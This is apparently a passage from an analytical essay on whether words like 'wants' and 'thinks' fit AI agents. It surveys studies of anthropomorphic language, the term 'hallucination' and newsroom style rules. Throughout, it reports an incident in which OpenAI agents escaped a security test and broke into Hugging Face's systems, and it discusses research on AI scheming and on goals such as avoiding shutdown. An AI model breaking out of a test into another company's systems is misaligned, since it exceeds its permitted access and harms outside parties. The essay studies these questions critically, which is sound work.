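On blame, Goedecke asked what we would say if overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face. We would hold the company responsible without denying that interns have minds, so he is right that responsibility and having a mind are logically separate questions. But Catalini's point was about where people look when they assign blame, and the example doesn't answer it, because the company could fire the interns and announce that it had dealt with the problem.

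### Lessons from the chimpanzees

Patel also relied on the agents' own words, since they called themselves a "collective" and wrote of "sacrifice". A year earlier, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, had explained why such evidence needs care. It compared research on whether AI systems *scheme*, or secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". She may have been inventing a name for the swan or naming the water and the bird separately. In 1979 the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what a teacher had just signed.

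Summerfield and colleagues thought the ape researchers had relied too much on anecdotes, seen human traits too readily, and lacked a clear theory to test. They saw the same faults in the research on scheming. They left open the possibility that AI can scheme, but wanted proper comparisons, such as checking whether a model still behaves suspiciously when doing so would not serve its supposed goal.

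The Hugging Face incident resolves part of their doubt, because the agents broke into a real company's systems and nobody had staged the scene, but it doesn't establish the agents' motives. An agent trained on human writing will describe its actions as people would, so its use of "sacrifice" is about as informative as "aha" in a reasoning trace. According to Cheung, early reports got the motive wrong, and "they wanted to" must have sounded as convincing then as it does now with the right motive.

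### Which forecasts improve

Goedecke's argument is about prediction, so it is fair to ask which predictions. These are some that people could make from what an agent is said to want:

| Forecast | Does "wants" help? |
|---|---|
| If one way to finish the task fails, the agent will try another. | Yes. OpenAI had trained the Hugging Face agents to be very persistent, and they were. |
| The agent won't go to extremes over a pointless test, because a person wouldn't. | No. These agents did. |
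| A model will do better work to bring about an outcome it says it prefers. | No, in the one experiment described below. |
| A model that shares money equally will go on doing so if somebody describes the choice differently. | Often not. |
| An agent will want the same things in its next conversation. | Not reliably, if each conversation is a separate agent. |
| Whatever an agent's goal is, it will try to gain resources and avoid being switched off. | People disagree. |

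The third forecast comes from *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, which tests whether models act on their stated preferences. Some people have inferred from models' choices between outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved, that models have values like ours. In the experiment, the quality of the models' work changed when the prompt urged them to make an effort, gave them a role to play or suggested that the task was harmful. It didn't change when good work would bring about an outcome they had said they preferred. The models can't already have been working as hard as possible, because the other prompts made a difference. If a person said she wanted to save lives but made no extra effort when lives depended on it, we would have reason to doubt her.

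In the money games in *What Do LLMs Want?*, most models favoured equal splits and disliked inequality more strongly than experimenters usually find people do. But when the prompt hid the social side of the situation, the models shifted towards keeping more for themselves. This doesn't show that the models have no preferences, because people's choices in such games also depend on how the experimenter describes the game. But anyone who uses "the model wants fairness" to predict a model's choices needs to know how the next prompt will be worded.

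The last forecast in the table, *instrumental convergence*, is that an agent with almost any goal will seek money, computing power and survival, because these are useful for almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) argues that the idea has been too vague to make real predictions and that its best version predicts AI behaviour poorly. Gowers draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same incident. He thinks it shows beyond reasonable doubt that AI can have the kind of wants people were worried about. Both could be partly right, since an agent can want to pass a test so much that it breaks into a company, without wanting power in general.

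Goedecke's evidence has a weakness that he only partly concedes. He listed the agents' human-like behaviour after the hack, and the list includes both agents that cooperated and agents that refused. People do both, so either result would have fitted the theory that agents are like people. He admits that it is "partly unfair" to count his opponents' wrong forecasts about what agents could do as failures to see how human agents are. Still, somebody who expected agents to divide up work and argue about it would have been less surprised than somebody who expected them only to produce text.

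Saying that an AI agent "wants" something seems to help us predict what it will do mostly within a single task, when we know what its instructions and training have pushed it towards. It helps less when the prediction depends on the rest of human psychology, such as a sense of proportion or a willingness to work harder for what we care about.

### Why "wants" is not like "spin"

Physicists could tell students which parts of the spinning-top image don't apply to an electron. Even those who disagree about whether anything in an electron turns agree on the equations. Specialists have no such agreement about "wants", and they dispute whether the word is true of AI agents in its ordinary sense. Goldstein and Lederman think that an agent in a conversation really does have desires. Cook and colleagues think that it plainly doesn't, and Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers "nothing much".

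A writer can still pass the definition test by choosing one definition of "wants" and keeping to it. Let "W1" mean behaving, within a task, in ways that fulfil an aim despite obstacles. "The agent W1s to pass the test, so watch for other ways in when you block one" is still good advice. But "the agent W1s to pass the test, so it will be upset if it fails" doesn't follow, because the definition of W1 doesn't include being upset. "It W1s to go on running, so switching it off would be cruel" doesn't follow either.

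But these failures don't show that the conclusions are false, and the inference test counts only false conclusions. We can't apply it here because we don't know whether any agent minds failing, so we can't tell whether a reader who concludes that one does is wrong. If agents feel nothing, "wants" may lead people to worry about them for no reason, but if some agents do feel something, people who have learned to treat the word as a figure of speech may ignore it.

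The answer may also change, as the "yet" in Shea's title allows. Developers release new agents every few months, so a sense of "want" that is too strong for this year's agents may fit later ones. Electrons haven't changed since 1925, so physicists had to get the definition right only once.

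## What mental words do to readers, reporters and researchers

Researchers have found that research papers often describe AI systems in human terms, such as by saying that they "want" or "know" things, but that news articles do so less than the researchers expected. In two experiments with nearly 1,800 people in total, changing the words made little difference to what readers thought. This work tested two assumptions usually made by people who object to such language, that it is everywhere and that it misleads readers.

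### How common the words are

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured human-like language in the abstracts of about 200,000 papers. They adapted a method that Cheng had introduced with other colleagues in *AnthroScore* (2024). It removes the word for the machine from a sentence, so that "The model struggles with long questions" becomes "____ struggles with long questions". An older language model, RoBERTa, then estimates which pronoun belongs in the gap. The score is

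*A* = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

If RoBERTa gave "he" and "she" a combined probability of 6% and "it" a probability of 3%, the score would be positive and the sentence would count as human-like.

An abstract counts as human-like if at least one sentence about a "system", "network" or "model" scores above zero. The share of such abstracts among 158,847 computer science papers rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. The paper's graph of the same trend has a scale that stops at 30%, so the rise is more certain than the exact levels. In an older collection of 41,836 abstracts on language processing, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022.

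These percentages make the language sound more common than it is. If each sentence about a model had a 10% chance of scoring above zero, an abstract with five such sentences would have a 41% chance of counting as human-like. Part of the rise could also come from abstracts mentioning models more often.

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University, working with two former students, searched a database of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for "AI" and "ChatGPT" paired with mental verbs such as "learns", "means", "needs" and "knows". The pairs were less frequent than earlier research and opinion pieces had suggested, and some, read in context, didn't treat the technology as a person. Aune told Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, that the result was the exact opposite of what she had expected.

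Both results can be right, because researchers and reporters write differently and a pair of words is a much smaller unit than an abstract. The two teams also treated the same words differently. "Learn" is one of the verbs most typical of sentences with a high AnthroScore, but in AI it is a technical term for a program adjusting its numbers to fit data. Mackiewicz and Aune could allow for that because they looked at the context. Likewise, "AI needs more electricity" implies no more about a mind than "the motor wants a tune-up" does.

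The news search could also miss language that describes machines as if they were human without using a mental verb, such as "hallucination" or an agent "going rogue". It would have missed most of what Martin found in the headlines about ENIAC, where writers favoured the noun "brain".

### Does the wording change what readers think?

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, had 954 people choose between two imaginary products, such as two drones or two AI tutors. Each product had a human-like description and a plain one, both under 80 words. Participants saw the human-like description of one product and the plain description of the other, and said which product they would trust for their own use or which would give its users better output.

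When asked about personal trust, participants chose the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985 (51%), which is not reliably different from an even split. The result for better output was almost the same.

One kind of language did seem to help, but the product seems to matter more than the verb. When the description presented the product as a thinker, with verbs such as "know" and "decide", people chose it for personal trust 53% of the time, averaged across two studies. The figure was 56.5% in the first study and 49.8% in the second, after the researchers had moved this kind of language to different products. Recommendation systems and personal assistants, which had done well as "thinkers" in the first study, did well again in the second when the descriptions presented them as agents. For drones in the first study, only 43% of choices went to the human-like description.

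Participants had to choose one product from each pair even if they trusted neither. Some said they had picked the lesser of two evils, and one said they would rather trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. The experiment therefore shows which product people preferred, but not how much they trusted it.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts and asked about more opinions. Before and after reading several pages of articles, their 815 American participants answered questions about blame for harm, loss of human control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. Most read about either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or plain wording. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version replaced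 this with "the mechanisms behind them".

Hou and colleagues compared the answers using *Bayes factors*, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven outcomes favoured no difference, five were inconclusive, and one, about whether AI will match human teachers, weakly favoured a difference.

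A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Their answers fitted a change in their view of AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change, which shows that one reading session can change people's opinions. They also became less confident in safety testing, but the survey questions about this differed before and after the reading, which could account for some of the shift.

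The experiment was a fairly direct test of critics' frequent argument that human-like wording hides the companies responsible for AI. The human-like text described recommendation systems as strongly influencing what people buy and watch, while the plain text described companies as using the systems to do so. The wording made no apparent difference to how much readers blamed developers. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which describing AI as an agent or as an instrument did affect judgments of responsibility. The effect may therefore depend on the wording and the question asked.

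Both versions of the text about language models also kept the term "AI", which the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Nanna Inie think may be particularly problematic. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) cites research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". Bender and Inie also write that human-like language promotes misplaced trust, but the 2024 experiment with the imaginary products, which they both worked on, found no such effect overall.

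Neither experiment asked whether AI is conscious. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people often judge minds on two dimensions: *agency*, which includes planning and self-control, and *experience*, which includes feeling. Someone who reads that a model "thinks" might believe it can plan without believing it can feel pain, so a study of the word would need to ask about both.

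One reading session may also be too short to show an effect. The participants had probably come across hundreds of descriptions of AI already, and a few more pages might not change an opinion formed by years of such language. Hou and colleagues leave this possibility open. "Thinks" hasn't failed the inference test so far, but the experiments tested only its immediate effects, and most of their questions had no false answer that readers could give.

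### When the machine does the talking

Inie and colleagues distinguish the language people use to describe a system from the human-like features its makers build into it, such as names, voices, faces, expressions of emotion and the word "I". A newspaper can avoid writing that a chatbot is glad, but it can't stop the chatbot from telling a user "I'm glad that helped".

There is better evidence that built-in features affect trust. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had human-like features. It also cites a study in which how human a robot seemed was among the strongest predictors of whether people trusted and obeyed it. Inie and colleagues describe another experiment, in which children aged 7 to 9 tended to repeat the wrong answers that a group of robots had unanimously given to a simple visual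 task.

Self-driving vehicles and robots are physical objects, so these results don't show that the words "I think" on a screen have the same effect. But fluent text alone may be enough. Freire and colleagues propose the term *linguistic pareidolia* for seeing a mind behind text that resembles human conversation, much as people see faces in clouds. They suggest that knowing the text comes from a computer may not prevent this. If so, changing "the model thinks" to "the model calculates" in a news report will do little to stop a reader from seeing a mind in a chatbot they then talk to for an hour.

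### What researchers may fail to try

Ibrahim and Cheng counted human-like terms because they suspect that such terms narrow their colleagues' ideas. They describe five assumptions that researchers make about language models, covering every stage from training to everyday use. The assumption about training is that human-like methods work best, and one example they give is the habit of making models reason in words.

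In *chain-of-thought prompting*, a user tells a model to work step by step, and the model writes out intermediate text before its answer. The name suggests that the thinking happens in this text, but before writing each word, the model computes a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that can favour several continuations at once. Suppose a model is solving a maze and its hidden state gives "left" a 55% chance and "right" 45%. If the model writes "left", the text contains no trace of the other option.

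Ibrahim and Cheng describe an alternative by Hao and colleagues, which feeds the model's hidden state back in as its next input instead of turning it into a word. The model can then carry out several steps before it writes anything. If researchers had called the intermediate text "P2", nobody would have had a reason to assume that it must be in English. Ibrahim and Cheng also cite work which found that examples made of random tokens could improve performance as much as chain-of-thought prompting did. This finding is easier to accept if, like Kambhampati, you don't regard the intermediate text as thoughts.

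This shows that there was an alternative, but not that the word "thought" kept people from seeing it. Hao and colleagues came up with it while the researchers around them were talking about chains of thought. Researchers also had a practical reason to begin with words, because language models learn from text. Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge that the comparison with people helped to produce chain-of-thought prompting, and they want researchers to work both with and without that comparison. A direct test would give two groups of researchers the same problem, call the intermediate steps "thoughts" for one group and "calculations" for the other, and count how many people in each group proposed a method without words.

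Keeping the words is also useful because people can monitor a written trace for signs of danger in a way they can't monitor a list of hidden numbers.

### Terms that gain from two meanings

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that people in AI benefit from using words with both a popular and a technical meaning. The popular meaning attracts attention and money, and if somebody objects, the speaker can say they meant the technical one. They call this *glosslighting*, from "glossary" and "gaslight".

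One of their examples is the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting. The paper left open whether the neural network is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title said the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Someone who read only the title would take away the stronger claim, while the caveat protected the researchers from criticism.

Glosslighting doesn't have to be deliberate. LaCroix and colleagues require only that the misunderstanding be foreseeable and that institutions reward the ambiguous word. This makes an accusation of glosslighting hard to refute, because almost any borrowed word will foreseeably confuse somebody. Dawkins could foresee that some readers would misunderstand "selfish", and the title helped to sell the book. The accusation is most useful when we can identify a benefit that depends on people being confused.

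### The case of "hallucination"

In AI, a *hallucination* is roughly a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to an article that doesn't exist. The word ordinarily means seeing or hearing something that isn't there.

The history of the word "hallucination" doesn't suggest that anyone planned to mislead. Popular accounts trace it to a 2015 blog post by one of OpenAI's founders, but LaCroix and colleagues found earlier uses. In 1982 a researcher in text processing used it for cases where a program completely misread a text and gave no sign of it. He thought it would probably be better if the program produced nothing. From 1985, researchers in image processing used the word approvingly, for output that was literally false but could still be useful.

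Critics say the word "hallucination" now benefits AI companies. In August 2026 somebody asked the Associated Press to ban it as an "inaccurate, industry-friendly term", according to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026). The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List*, which recommends replacements for technical terms, says the word lets a model's makers evade responsibility, whereas failures in other software are called bugs. LaCroix and colleagues say it suggests a mind that can perceive things.

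But "hallucination" is an odd word for a sales pitch, because it makes the product sound unreliable. A company that wanted to play down its product's mistakes could call them "inaccuracies".

LaCroix and colleagues quote the headline "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans". In the technical sense of "hallucinate", this means that models state falsehoods as fact less often than people do. The comparison would be strange in the ordinary sense, because the models may not be able to see anything. The technical claim doesn't depend on that sense, since researchers could still test it by counting falsehoods if the label "H1" replaced "hallucinate".

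A model that answers from its training alone checks no facts, whether its answer is right or wrong. The word "hallucinate" may lead people to suppose that it normally does check them, because a person who hallucinates usually sees what is there and is having a temporary lapse. That impression could help companies sell their models.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, correct this idea but go too far the other way. They write that there is no fundamental difference, on the system's side, between desirable and undesirable output. Yet some models can estimate fairly well which of their answers are true, and researchers can use probes to find internal records that distinguish simple true statements from false ones, even if the model doesn't use those records.

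The charge of glosslighting is therefore weaker for "hallucination" than for "reasoning". Both words can mislead, but "reasoning" makes a product sound better, while "hallucination" mostly makes it sound unreliable. LaCroix and colleagues report no experiment on what people infer from either word.

### Substitutes and what they cost

Bender and Inie recommend describing AI by what people use it for. Instead of saying that a chatbot is "good at" something, which suggests a skill, we should say what it is "good for". They also offer a list of replacements, including these:

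| Usual term | Replacement | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Image labeling | No longer, and describes what the program produces |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT | No longer, and gives the action to the students |
| Goal | Success condition | States what counts as success, but not that the system will keep trying |
| Hallucination | Undesirable output | Omits that the output is false |
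| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator | Nearly six times as long, with new connotations |

The first two changes lose no information. "Undesirable output" loses the most. Correct instructions for making a poison are undesirable but not false, and a novelist may want a model to invent a scholarly article. "Factual error", one of the Inclusive Naming Initiative's suggestions, is closer in meaning. But the list also includes "false positive", which to a doctor means a test result that wrongly indicates a disease.

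Like Wallace's "survival of the fittest", the replacement for "AI agent" removes one false suggestion and introduces another. A "manipulator" can be a person who controls others by devious means, so the word still has human associations. "Unverified" would become false once somebody verified the software. Bender and Inie are pleased that the initials make a "suitably gross acronym", so they chose the phrase partly for its connotations.

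They admit that some of their replacements are long and clunky, and they invite better ideas for "AI agent". They also think the extra effort helps, because it makes people stop and consider what the technology does. That may be true for a writer who spends a minute choosing the term, but a reader who sees "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" ten times in one article will probably start skipping it.

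Replacing a mental word can also make prediction harder. An engineer who reads "the agent tried to get round the firewall" has more reason to watch the other routes than one who reads "the software sent requests that the firewall blocked".

### Rules for newsrooms

In August 2023, the Associated Press added its first guidance on AI to its stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow. According to Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, the guidance advised journalists to avoid gendered pronouns for AI and language that attributes human characteristics to it. It also advised them to explain how well a system works, who makes money from it and whom it may harm.

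In September 2026, a month after the argument over how to describe the Hugging Face hack, the Associated Press issued a blunter reminder: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand" (quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*). Supporters of AI objected loudly, and Landymore (2026) mocked them in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* ("Can we say that AI 'thinks' and 'understands'?"), reported that specialists found the advice too categorical.

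They had a point, because whether a model understands something depends on the definition, and philosophers who have studied the question disagree about whether models have desires. A stylebook can tell reporters to stay neutral, but this statement takes a side. Mackiewicz also thinks strict lists of permitted and forbidden words are a mistake, because the same verb can mean different things in different sentences. She and Aune advise writers to consider how their particular audience will interpret a word.

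The reminder's practical advice to journalists is easier to defend. It was to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. A reporter following it might replace "The AI wanted to escape" with "OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into another company's systems". The new sentence is longer, but it names the company, describes what happened, and is true whether or not an AI can want things.

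Even people who support the rule find it hard to explain an agent's behaviour without a mental comparison. The columnist in Columbia Journalism Review compares the Hugging Face hack to a child in the family who worked out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. Nobody would say that the child had "escaped containment", she argues, because the child just had good pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation". The comparison makes the hack less frightening by likening the agents to somebody who wanted something.

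### Has anyone changed their vocabulary?

There is little sign of it so far. In October 2026, a month after the reminder, the same columnist had lost count of the stories about AI agents "going rogue". In November the trade magazine Editor & Publisher ran another appeal to journalists, Davis's *AI needs a new vocabulary*. PMJA, an association of public media journalists, still included "hallucination" in *Your AI vocabulary cheat sheet* (2026), which it produced for a training event in September. The cheat sheet lists the AP Stylebook among its sources.

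Researchers haven't changed much either. Luccioni and another colleague had recommended that scientific papers avoid "language model" and use terms that describe how a system is built. LaCroix and colleagues, who include Luccioni, repeat this recommendation in a paper that refers to "LLMs" throughout. Without the established term, readers would hardly have known what the paper was about, and anyone who tries to replace such a term alone faces the same difficulty.

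The Associated Press seems to have accepted this for "AI agent". According to Talking Biz News, the AP's 2026 stylebook has an entry for the term and advises writers to explain what the particular agent is for. The explanation takes one clause per article, and readers can still search for the usual name.

Mackiewicz and Aune found few mental verbs, perhaps because some newsrooms had been following the advice all along, or perhaps because reporters never used many. Someone could find out by counting these verbs before and after August 2023, both in newspapers that follow the stylebook and in newspapers that don't, and comparing the changes.
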